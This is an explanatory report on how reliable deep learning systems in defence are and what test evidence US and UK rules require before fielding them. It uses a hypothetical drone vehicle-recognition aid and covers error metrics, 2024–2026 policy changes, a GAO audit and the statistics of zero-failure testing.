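# Reliability of deep learning systems in defence and the evidence needed before they are used

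## What reliability means for a learned system in military use

Deep learning is a way of building software in which a many-layered neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable coefficients, learns its behaviour mainly from examples. Conventional software follows rules that engineers write. Armed forces want deep learning for tasks that nobody knows how to write down as rules, such as recognising a vehicle in an aerial photograph, and some appear to use it in war already. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites reports of basic autonomy guiding drones in Ukraine and of Israel using AI for targeting in Gaza. Errors in such work can kill people or lose a mission, so before commanders field a system, they need to know how often it will fail and in what circumstances.

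A hypothetical recognition aid on a surveillance drone is a simple example to which each kind of evidence about reliability can be applied. A camera films the ground, and a neural network gives each vehicle in the picture a score between 0 and 1. The software draws a box around the vehicle and labels it "military" if the score exceeds a threshold and "civilian" otherwise. An operator at a ground station watches the labelled video and decides whether to report the vehicle, follow it or ignore it. The aid carries no weapon.

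### Training, and the missing specification

To train the network, people first collect thousands of aerial pictures and mark each vehicle as military or civilian. These marks serve as the ground truth, the record of what was actually there, and testers check the network's output against them. Engineers then choose the network's form. Each layer takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by coefficients called weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. The first layer receives the brightness of the pixels and the last produces the score. The weights are random at the start, so the first scores are useless.

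A learning algorithm then adjusts the weights by repetition. It runs a batch of pictures through the network and measures the error with a loss function, a formula whose value grows as the score departs from the correct label. If f(x; w) is the score for picture x under weights w, and y is the label, training searches for weights that make the average loss over n pictures small:

(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

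For each batch, the algorithm calculates which small change to every weight would lower the loss, then makes that change. Engineers check progress on separate validation pictures and stop training when progress levels off. They then score the finished network on test pictures that were not used in training. Developers commonly hold back 10 to 30 per cent of the data for this test, according to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025).

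In conventional software, engineers break a requirement into smaller, more exact ones until each corresponds to a piece of code that a tester can check. A requirement that a drone fly home when its battery falls below 20 per cent becomes a few readable lines. When a network is trained to recognise military vehicles, nobody writes down what one looks like. The network learns weights, hundreds of millions of them in some vision models, which have no plain meaning individually. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, describes much of what users require of such an algorithm as "imprecisely captured in the training data". For example, if most of the military trucks in the training pictures stand on mud and most of the civilian ones on asphalt, the network can reach a low loss by responding to mud, and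 a reviewer would not find this by reading the code.

The gap also limits what a test can show. An engineer who measures an aircraft's performance at two speeds can usually estimate it for the speeds between, because the physics makes performance change smoothly and the exceptions, such as the region near the speed of sound, can be predicted. The Department of Defense cautions its testers that many learned models lack this smoothness and that in most cases no theory predicts where their performance will change abruptly. Poor performance may occur at scattered points inside the range of conditions as well as at its edges, so good results for the drone aid at 300 and 500 metres do not guarantee good results at 400. Jordan and Sparrow (2025), in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, a briefing on the guidebook, therefore repeat its judgement that comprehensive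 testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components. Tests remain informative about the conditions they sample, but applying their results to other conditions needs further support.

### What a neurosymbolic system adds

A neurosymbolic system combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or logic. The symbolic part is older technology, consisting of programs that manipulate concepts meaningful to people. For testing purposes, the Department of Defense regards such programs as "just software". Suppose the network in the drone aid reports features it detects, such as tracks, a turret or a red cross, instead of producing the label itself. Two written rules then determine whether a vehicle is labelled "military". Under the first, a vehicle with tracks and a turret is military. Under the second, a vehicle with a red cross never receives that label, whatever else the network reports,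 and the software prompts the operator to look more closely.

An engineer can read the second rule, a lawyer can object to it, and a tester can confirm that the software always applies it. But the rule depends on what the network detects. If the network detects nine red crosses in ten, the rule will not protect the tenth ambulance, and mud over the cross may stop the rule from working at all. Other designs use the rules in training, for instance by adding a penalty to the loss whenever an output breaks one, which makes violations rarer but still possible. Writing the rules down lets people check part of the system's behaviour against them, but the perception network still needs the same evidence as any other network.

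### Two errors and their costs

The drone aid can label a military vehicle civilian, which testers call a false negative, or a civilian vehicle military, which they call a false positive. A false negative may let an armoured column reach troops who had no warning. A false positive may put a family car on a target list, and its passengers may die if everyone who handles the report accepts the label.

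An overall accuracy figure does not show this difference. Suppose the drone passes over 1,000 vehicles, of which 50 are military. The aid finds 45 of the 50 and wrongly labels 38 of the 950 civilian vehicles as military. It is right 957 times, an accuracy of 95.7 per cent. An aid that labelled every vehicle civilian would find none of the military vehicles and still be 95 per cent accurate. The Department of Defense gives a more extreme example of a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack and is 99.99999 per cent accurate.

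Recall and precision are more useful measures here. Recall is the share of military vehicles that the aid finds, which is 45 out of 50, or 90 per cent. Precision is the share of "military" labels that are correct, which is 45 out of 83, or 54 per cent, so almost half of these labels are wrong.

Engineers can move the threshold to reduce one type of error, but this increases the other. Let a be the harm from missing a military vehicle and b the harm from mislabelling a civilian one. The total harm from the errors above is then 5a + 38b. Suppose a higher threshold gives 15 misses and 8 false labels, for a total of 15a + 8b. The higher threshold is better whenever b is more than a third of a. Engineers can also weight the two errors differently in the loss function, as Dstl recommends for cases like a car's software mistaking a stop sign for a 50 mph limit. Commanders and their legal advisers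 should set a and b, because these values are judgements about lives and missions that experiments on the network cannot provide.

### Reliability and operating conditions

Reliability is the probability that a system does what is required, under stated conditions, over a stated period or number of uses. A system that is usually right on a single use can still be unlikely to get through many uses without an error. The aid above labels 96 per cent of civilian vehicles correctly. If a mission passes 200 civilian vehicles and errors are independent, the chance that the aid labels them all correctly is 0.96 to the power of 200, about 0.0003, or one mission in 3,500. The true figure could be quite different because real errors tend to cluster. A network that mislabels a van in one frame will probably mislabel it in the next. Engineers often summarise the reliability of machinery as the mean time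 between failures. Software does not wear out, and the Department of Defense expects learned systems to need new measures because their errors are unpredictable in timing and size.

The figures change with conditions even when the network stays the same. In the table below, only the traffic varies, while recall stays at 90 per cent and the network falsely labels 4 per cent of civilian vehicles.

| | Ordinary road | Front-line road |
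|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 50 | 500 |
| Civilian vehicles | 950 | 500 |
| Military vehicles found | 45 | 450 |
| Civilian vehicles labelled military | 38 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 95.7% | 93.0% |
| Precision | 54% | 96% |

An operator would have good reason to believe the network's "military" label on the front-line road, but on the ordinary road the same label is correct only slightly more than half the time.

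Recall and the rate of false labels will also change in practice. Snow, a new camera or nets draped over the opponent's trucks can each produce distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used for training or testing and the data the system receives in use. Dstl compares the problem to driving a vehicle designed for American interstates on British country roads. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI, describes these models' dependence on operating conditions as commonly high and "difficult-to-anticipate".

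Operating conditions are the stated range of places, weather, sensors, targets and opponents for which a reliability claim is made. A usable claim for the drone aid might be that it achieves at least 90 per cent recall and falsely labels at most 4 per cent of civilian vehicles, in clear daylight, from 300 to 800 metres, with a named camera, over temperate farmland in summer, for listed vehicle types without camouflage. The number of trials needed to support those percentages is a separate calculation, which can't be done until the conditions are listed. The percentages give no assurance outside those conditions.

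### Robustness, safety and explanation

Official usage sometimes covers several qualities with the word "reliable". The Department of Defense's manual, for example, defines "reliable" AI as having well-defined uses within which testers examine its safety, security and effectiveness together. Distinguishing these qualities is more helpful, because a system can have one without another, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

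Robustness is how well performance holds when inputs change, whether naturally or because an opponent alters them. If the drone aid finds 90 per cent of military vehicles over summer farmland and 40 per cent after snowfall, it may be reliable within its stated conditions, but it is not robust. An aid that labels everything civilian is robust but useless, because snow and camouflage paint do not affect its performance, but it never identifies a military vehicle.

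Safety is about harm, and an aid can meet its reliability requirement and still be unsafe. It could, for example, keep within its limit of 4 per cent false labels while giving most of those false labels to ambulances. Another aid might leave four vehicles in five unlabelled for operators to judge themselves. That would do little harm as long as operators had time to look, but the aid would leave most of its work undone.

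An explanation is information given to a person about why a system produced an output. For the drone aid, it might be a coloured overlay on the pixels that most affected the score. Suppose the overlay highlights a drainpipe on a truck, and the operator takes it for a gun barrel. The explanation correctly showed what drove the score, but the label was still wrong. The explanation may even have strengthened automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence shows it to be wrong. Conversely, an aid with an excellent record might offer no explanation.

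### Developmental and operational testing

Defence ministries divide testing by its purpose. Developmental testing is done during design to find faults and check that the system meets its specifications. In operational testing, real users try the system in realistic conditions to judge whether it is effective and suitable for its mission. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, makes much the same distinction and adds that contractors and the government both conduct developmental tests, while the government conducts operational ones. The Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, which oversees developmental testing in the Pentagon, also uses developmental testing to decide whether a system is ready for the operational stage.

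In developmental tests of the drone aid, engineers would run pictures held back from training through the network, vary altitude and light, and study the failures. They would repeat the tests on the drone's own processor because, as Dstl notes, hardware in the field may store numbers less precisely than the computers used for training. In the operational test, an ordinary crew would fly the drone over a range where a mock enemy hides some vehicles and others act as civilian traffic. *DoDI 5000.98* (2024), the Department of Defense instruction behind such tests, defines operational effectiveness by how well "the unit equipped with the system" can carry out its missions, so the test would score the drone, the aid and the crew together.

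An aid can pass a laboratory test and still fail in an operational trial. If nearly half its alarms are false, a tired crew may stop looking at them and miss vehicles it has correctly detected, even if its recall in the laboratory was 90 per cent. Jordan and Sparrow list three components of a model's trustworthiness: it does what it should, it avoids what it should not do, and people use it correctly. Testing the third requires people using the model, as in an operational trial, rather than just a set of held-back pictures. However, a trial covers far fewer vehicles and kinds of weather than a laboratory can test on a computer overnight.

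Retraining complicates both kinds of test. The Department of Defense's manual warns that several training runs on the same data may produce different models. A network retrained after a trial is therefore in effect a new system, and engineers must argue that the old results still apply to it. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Besides test results, it can draw on formal verification, which proves mathematically that a model satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated range. It can also draw on a runtime monitor, a simpler component that has itself been checked, which watches the learned component in operation and takes over or stops it near a limit.

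### The same kind of network in other roles

Errors in the surveillance drone example are less dangerous because a person decides whether to act on each label. If the network guides a weapon, that person may have only seconds to intervene or may be absent. A false label that would have made the surveillance operator look again can then lead to an attack on civilians. The cost b in the sum above is therefore much higher, and a threshold that suited surveillance may no longer be acceptable.

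A learned system that controls an aircraft issues many steering commands each second, and each command changes the system's next input. Small errors can therefore compound, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop and wait for help as a ground vehicle often can.

A neural network that defends computers faces an extreme version of the ordinary-road case in the table. If it monitors ten million harmless events a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand, it raises 10,000 false alarms, on a day with perhaps only one real intrusion. If the software disconnects machines automatically, each false alarm can cut off a friendly user, while the intruder can change methods and try again.

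## What defence rules require before fielding, and how far they are followed

Before the drone aid could enter service, its developers would have to satisfy several layers of rules, some much easier to set aside than others. In the United States, the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War) must obey statutes passed by Congress. The department's staff must follow its directives and manuals, but its leaders can rewrite or waive them, and its guidebooks are only advice. Almost all of the department's specific requirements and advice for learned systems are in directives, manuals and guidebooks.

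### Autonomous weapons and senior review

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which replaced a 2012 directive, is the main American rule on weapons that select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, such as homing munitions that lock on after launch (DefenseScoop, 2023). Developers must check the hardware and software of both kinds of weapon and test the complete system in realistic conditions. The results should give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts, that it will keep to the time and area its commander intended, and that its failures will be rare and limited in effect. If engineers change the software after the operational test, they must test it again.

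Autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development begins and again before fielding. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must give the first approval, and a similar group must give the second. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised defences that protect bases and ships against sudden attack, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need. The directive would not cover the surveillance aid, because it excludes systems that are not weapons, even if their labels later help someone choose a target.

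Scharre (2023), of CNAS, points out that the new text replaces the 2012 word "ensure" with "provide sufficient confidence", and calls this a softer requirement. The new wording is arguably more accurate, since no finite number of trials can ensure that a weapon will work, but it leaves reviewers to decide how much confidence is sufficient. The Department of Defense's public summary of the directive lists demonstrated reliability "under realistic conditions" among the requirements for a weapon, but also gives no figure.

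Outsiders know little about how the reviews work in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review in the seven years since the directive appeared. When campaigners asked a defence official in January 2023 whether any had, he declined to discuss individual systems. The department may still have followed its rule. The armed forces may have fielded only exempt or semi-autonomous weapons, or may have kept the reviews secret. Congress has since ordered annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

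### Evidence for operational tests

The Department of Defense's December 2024 manual on operational testing is much more specific about evidence. It covers armed and unarmed AI-enabled systems that the department buys through its acquisition process, so it would apply to the surveillance aid.

Developers first share their test pictures with the government's testers, who also keep an independent set that the developers never see. This set must have no pictures in common with the developers' sets and must include faulty inputs and conditions missing from the training data. For an aid trained over summer farmland, it might contain snow scenes and frames from a damaged camera. The programme's manager must also give testers access to the training data so that they can tell whether their new pictures differ much from those the network learned from. The department suggests measuring that difference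 when judging whether a test was adequate.

Testers must examine the network inside the complete system, and may also examine it alone. For the drone aid, this would mean running the network on the aircraft's own processor and flying it with a crew. Testers would record how often the aid labels vehicles correctly and how quickly it responds. They would also assess whether the crew can predict and interpret its behaviour and notice when it does something unexpected. The department wants testers to evaluate "interpretability", the degree to which people can interpret a model's decisions, alongside safety and security. Live-fire tests, which examine how well a system survives attack, must include attempts to deceive the network and to corrupt its training data.

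Evidence gathering continues after fielding. The manager must plan how to monitor the system and state in advance which changes will trigger new tests. Testers must help the armed forces detect drift in the incoming data and return to an earlier version of the model if performance falls. They must also collect evidence and develop a rationale for performance across the full range of operating conditions, which comes close to requiring an assurance case.

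The department excluded reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, from these procedures until test methods for them mature. This is a large gap, because engineers often use reinforcement learning to train systems that steer vehicles or aircraft, and the department's leaders have since been keenest to adopt generative models. Detailed procedures therefore cover a vehicle recogniser trained on labelled pictures, but not a system that learned to fly an aircraft by trial and error or a language model that summarises intelligence.

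The 2025 guidebook on developmental testing, which Jordan and Sparrow summarise, covers the earlier stage but is advisory. It treats comprehensive testing of many AI components as infeasible, so engineers have to choose a sample of conditions to test and justify their choice.

### British policy and the legal review of weapons

The British counterpart is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. A JSP, or joint service publication, sets rules for the whole ministry. This one tells project teams how to apply five principles that the ministry adopted in 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability. The reliability principle requires systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". Teams must produce evidence throughout a system's life, in proportion to its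 risks, and each major part of the ministry appoints a senior officer to be responsible for its use of AI. Unlike Directive 3000.09, the policy covers AI in offices and support work as well as in weapons.

It is hard to judge how far British projects comply. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025) describes the governance, training and risk management that officials were putting in place. As the title suggests, the work was at an early stage, and the account comes from the officials responsible for it. An outside audit of individual projects would be stronger evidence.

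Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, also requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon's use in some or all circumstances. This duty applies whenever a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon. Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but its Department of Defense's own rules require legal reviews of weapons.

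Article 36 does not prescribe a test method, but whether a weapon guided by a neural network is lawful depends heavily on test results. International law prohibits weapons that their users cannot direct at a specific military target. To judge a conventional bomb, a lawyer can look at its accuracy and blast radius. For a weapon guided by a neural network, the lawyer also needs to know how often it mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones, and in which places and weather. Satisfactory results in open farmland may not hold in a town. The article also leaves open whether a retrained network counts as a new weapon and needs another review. Few states publish their reviews, so outsiders rarely learn what evidence the lawyers had.

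### The absence of a numerical threshold

None of these texts appears to set a minimum level of reliability. The Department of Defense's manual lists accuracy, precision and recall as measures that test plans should include, but each programme sets the values its model must reach. One programme could require 70 per cent recall from a vehicle recogniser and another could require 95 per cent, and both could fully comply with the manual.

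The acceptable error rate depends on a system's role and operating conditions, which is a good reason not to fix one figure for all systems. Regulators can still set limits according to how serious a failure would be. Civil aviation authorities, for example, expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Defence ministries could set limits for certain classes of error, such as attacks on civilians, and let programmes set the others. At present, the people who decide what error rate is acceptable may also be under pressure to deliver on time.

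### New American policy in 2026

Three documents from 2026 changed the conditions under which American officials apply these rules. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy on 9 January that calls for an "AI-first" force. It allows waivers of requirements not set by statute and asks the department to adopt new commercial models within 30 days of their release. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published on 14 October 2026, adds that the strategy set new development timelines and told the department to measure what AI contributes to missions. The strategy also called for models without supplier usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications.

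Officials could waive the requirements for much of the evidence described above. Federal law requires realistic operational tests before major weapon programmes go into full production, and officials can't waive that requirement. But many AI projects are smaller, or are software for equipment already in service, and their detailed requirements come from the department's own manuals. The 30-day target is also short compared with the time needed to plan a trial with crews. It applies mainly to generative models, which the operational test manual excludes, so evaluators have to rely on separate tools for language models.

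President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* lists its four pillars as adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under assurance, AI for national security must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and agencies must test it for security and reliability. The same pillar requires contract terms that stop a supplier from disabling or altering a system in use. These terms protect the armed forces' access to a system but are not evidence that it works. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the memorandum also replaced its Biden-era predecessor and the associated guidance, which had asked agencies to assess and test high-impact uses before deployment. The budget office and the Committee on National Security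 Systems are to issue new governance policy.

Trump also gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, but no updated text appears to have become public by early November. The directive's definitions matter as much as its test requirements, because they determine which weapons go to senior review. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions and notes that people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. If the new text moved some weapons from the autonomous to the semi-autonomous class, they would no longer go through the review, even though their reliability had not changed.

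Congress has concentrated on organisation and reporting. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires a security framework for AI, a team from several offices to assess models, and protected environments for experiments. These provisions do not appear to set a required level of reliability. For fiscal year 2027, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a command for robotic and autonomous systems with authority over its own operational tests. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes this as a Senate-only provision that might not be adopted.

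The third document, which Hegseth signed on 28 September, covers counter-drone weapons and sensors, whether or not these weapons and sensors use learned components. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of delay against the risk of using a system. Officials who approve equipment are to grant interim or conditional approval when tests indicate low or manageable risk, while others complete the longer documentation. If an official refuses a request, a signed explanation goes to the joint task force on drones. If an official does not answer within 30 days, the requester notifies Hegseth's office.

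The memorandum still requires some testing before an interim approval. The department's announcement, published in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, stresses that the policy authorises no breach of law and no compromise to public safety. Legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days from when the lawyers have the necessary information. For a learned system, much depends on whether that information includes error rates for the place where the commander wants to use it.

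Reusing earlier results requires similar care. If one service has tested a system, another must use its documents to speed approval for commanders who face the same threat. This avoids repeating work on a radio jammer that behaves the same everywhere. But a camera that learned to recognise drones over a desert base may do worse among seabirds on a coast, even if the drones are identical. The memorandum allows a new weapons safety review when a material change creates a new risk, but officials would have to recognise the move to the coast as such a change.

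In November, Hegseth replaced the memorandum with a corrected version. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". This mostly pushes officials towards approval, because a refusal creates a record that superiors will see and an approval may not create one. The corrected version sends completed legal reviews to the department's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. It also drops a line about a fielding review that a deputy general counsel was to help coordinate.

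### What GAO found in ten projects

GAO's October audit is the best public evidence on how American projects apply the department's AI principles. It concerns responsible AI, the department's name for its approach to making AI trustworthy and lawful. In 2020 the department adopted five ethical principles, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A memorandum of May 2021 turned them into six areas of work, called tenets: governance, military users' trust, the product and acquisition life cycle, requirements, the wider AI ecosystem and the workforce. The tenet on users' trust covers testing and real-time monitoring. Under the tenet on requirements, programmes should include responsible AI in their requirements for a system.

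These tenets are weaker than a directive. Alissa Czyz, who led the audit, told NPR that they come from a memorandum rather than a department instruction, though the department has signalled that its staff should implement them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) includes the interview and the answers of ten officials, who each reported on one project. The projects covered automatic target recognition, surveillance data processing and support for tactical decisions, among other work.

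The table gives three of the results. The last column shows the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of all projects, assuming GAO had drawn the ten at random.

| Answer | Officials out of 10 | Interval for all projects, if random |
|---|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in operational use | 6 | 26–88% |
| Requirements were not aligned with the tenets | 4 | 12–74% |
| Did not know whether monitoring would continue after deployment | 3 | 7–65% |

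Ten answers would give little information about the 378 uses of AI that the department had counted by February 2026, even if the cases had been selected at random. GAO did not select them at random, so the intervals do not strictly apply and the true shares could lie outside them. The officials were also describing their own projects, and the survey did not measure how well any system worked.

The answers on risk are the hardest to interpret. A team that has identified risks may have a more dangerous system than the other four teams, or it may have looked for risks more carefully, as the rules require.

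News reports word the second answer differently. NPR reports that four officials said the requirements were not aligned with the tenets. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that, for these four, no requirements matched the tenets. On either reading, the four projects had not written responsible AI into their requirements. But they may only have left out the relevant clauses, and a project can test its system thoroughly without them.

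The answer on monitoring is more troubling for reliability, because without monitoring, people may not notice a distribution shift until an error causes harm. Some of the projects were at an early stage, as Czyz pointed out, so the three officials may not yet have needed a plan. Most of the ten had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets.

GAO's findings about the department's central office do not depend on the sample. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April 2026. The division in charge had filled three of its ten posts, and officials did not expect to fill the rest during a reorganisation. A council meant to help the department's components solve common problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials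 from four components told GAO that more collaboration could have eased difficulties they faced in that period.

The department agreed to give the council a charter and to address the staffing. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* notes that GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering action on two older recommendations, on who handles AI collaboration and who identifies the AI workforce. In an earlier audit, GAO found that the agencies it examined, including the Department of Defense, were not yet systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, so a programme office can repeat a mistake that another office has already made.

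### Cuts at the operational test office

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which wrote the operational test manual, has shrunk since publishing it. The director answers to the secretary of defense and reports to Congress, independently of the services that buy weapons. The director approves test plans for programmes on an oversight list. Under the manual, exceptions to its procedures for these programmes also need the director's approval.

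In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader) and end its contractor support. He argued that an internal review had found redundant functions that no statute required and that slowed weapons delivery. Officials expected to save more than $300 million a year.

The cuts leave fewer people outside the programmes who can question a test plan or examine the data, though the services' own test agencies still run operational trials. Reviewing tests of a learned system takes more effort than reviewing those of a conventional one, because the reviewer must compare test data with training data and decide whether results for one version of a network apply to the next. There is no public count of the faults the smaller office has missed, and one would be hard to make because such faults may only appear once a system is in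 use.

### The case for speed and the case for testing

Officials who favour speed argue that slow approval also leads to deaths. In a speech at SpaceX in January, Hegseth called staffing and committee cycles of months and years unacceptable. He argued that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not do quite what its users intend. Counter-drone officials can point to the unauthorised drones that have repeatedly flown over American bases. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a task force spokesperson who rejected "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat".

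A simple calculation shows when this argument succeeds. Suppose that a new defence would prevent d deaths a month and that further tests would take m months. Let p be the probability that these tests would find and remove a serious fault, and let h be the number of deaths the fault would otherwise cause. Fielding the system at once is better when

d × m > p × h

If the defence would prevent one death a month and the tests take three months, waiting would lead to three deaths. With a 10 per cent chance of a fault that would kill 20 people, immediate fielding would lead to two deaths on average and is the better choice. With a 20 per cent chance, it would lead to four, and waiting is better.

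The calculation supports treating delay as a risk, and an approval process that ignored d would sometimes lead to bad decisions. But the decision in the example changes when p rises from 10 to 20 per cent, and officials cannot tell those values apart without test results. Pressure to record every delay may also give delay too much weight, because commanders can often see the harm from it in the attacks they suffer, while a fault stays hidden until someone looks for it.

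Critics also argue that responsible practice is compatible with speed. Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". In his view, operators learn from testing what a system can and cannot do, and people who know its limits are less likely to defer to it when they shouldn't. The department argued in 2022 that trust would speed adoption, because hesitant users don't use the tools they are given. That is plausible for the drone aid, which is of no use if crews ignore its alarms, but GAO's survey did not measure whether projects that followed the tenets reached users sooner.

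Some of the officials pressing for speed also promise to judge systems by their performance. In September Hegseth launched Project Agincourt, a programme to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems and prepare a command for them by October 2027. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in a letter of 19 October that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine which systems the department expands and which it cuts. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes their promise that systems "will not be declared ready on paper", but notes that the letter gives no date for the start of operational testing.

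Exercises with real units can reveal problems that laboratory tests would miss, and frequent trials suit software that changes every few weeks. However, a competition shows only which entry did best on the day, and the winner may still fail too often for its task. Combat provides evidence only after the system has put people at risk. According to the National Law Review, a joint task force for autonomous warfare is likely to handle operational testing, training and deployment together. It could learn quickly from its own trials, but it would also be judging whether systems it had been ordered to field were ready.

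## How many tests a reliability claim needs

Once a programme has chosen the error rate it will accept, testers can use probability theory to calculate the fewest trials that could support a claim that the system meets it. They must first define what counts as a trial and what counts as a failure. For the drone aid, a trial could be one military vehicle passing under the camera, and a failure could be the aid not detecting it.

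### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the aid fails with probability p on each trial, and that the trials are independent, so the result of one does not change the odds on the next. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. An unreliable aid can still have a lucky run, so testers choose a small probability a and run enough trials to make such luck no more likely than a:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ a, which gives n ≥ ln(a) / ln(1 − p)

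To claim with 95 per cent confidence that a system's failure rate is at most p, testers need about 3/p trials, all of them successful. A claim of at most one failure in 100 takes 299 trials, and a claim of at most one in 1,000 takes 2,995. The 95 per cent means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. It is not the probability that the system meets the limit.

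A clean run is a harsh requirement even for a good system. An aid that fails once in 10,000 trials is ten times better than the one-in-1,000 limit, yet it has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials. Testers can plan to permit one failure, but they then need more trials, because the chances of no failure and of exactly one must together stay below a:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ a

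For the one-in-1,000 claim, n rises to about 4,740. The better aid now passes 92 per cent of the time.

The same reasoning applies to the earlier example, in which the drone aid found 45 of 50 military vehicles, a recall of 90 per cent. An aid with a true recall of 80 per cent would find at least 45 about one time in 20, so at 95 per cent confidence the result supports a claim of only about 80 per cent. To claim 90 per cent at the same confidence, testers would need 103 vehicles with no more than five misses.

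### Failures too rare to test for

The number of trials needed is inversely proportional to the claimed failure rate. Demonstrating that an aircraft meets civil aviation's limit of about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take about 3 billion hours without such a failure. One aircraft flying continuously would need some 340,000 years, and a fleet of 10,000 would need 34. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that even this limit leaves about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because protection from the enemy depends on sophisticated technology, which conflicts with the simple designs that help protect against faults.

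The NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) examined two apparent ways around the problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. One is the reliability growth model, which projects how the failure rate will fall as engineers find and remove faults. They fitted such a model to a program from an earlier experiment. After the first repair, the program failed on 98 per cent of inputs, and after the sixth, on fewer than 0.1 per cent. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults before the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight fell to one in a billion, and finding the last fault would take about 340,000 years of testing.

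The other is redundancy, in which three teams write separate programs for the same task and the system adopts the majority answer. If each program fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But independence is hard to justify. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program each ran on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Neural networks that learned from the same pictures may well miss the same camouflaged truck, so relying on a vote among them requires evidence of how often they fail together.

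In Littlewood and Strigini's model, if a system has run for t hours without a failure and an observer had no earlier knowledge of it, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next t hours. A thousand failure-free hours are therefore a poor basis for a claim about a million. A developer's record also gives limited assurance. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all of n earlier projects, then by similar reasoning the chance that it will do so again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next project has about an 8 per cent chance of falling short.

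Littlewood and Strigini's argument is about what people can know before a system enters service. Software might fail only once in a billion hours without anyone being able to show this in advance. In a later paper, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they stress that they never set a fixed numerical limit on what testing could support. Faster computers had by then made much longer simulated tests practical. With enough simulated trials, however, the main doubt becomes whether the simulator and the software that marks the answers are correct.

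*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), applied the zero-failure rule to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show at 95 per cent confidence that its cars do no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years of continuous driving by 100 cars at 25 miles an hour. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. Injuries and crashes are more common, so a few million miles could be enough for those.

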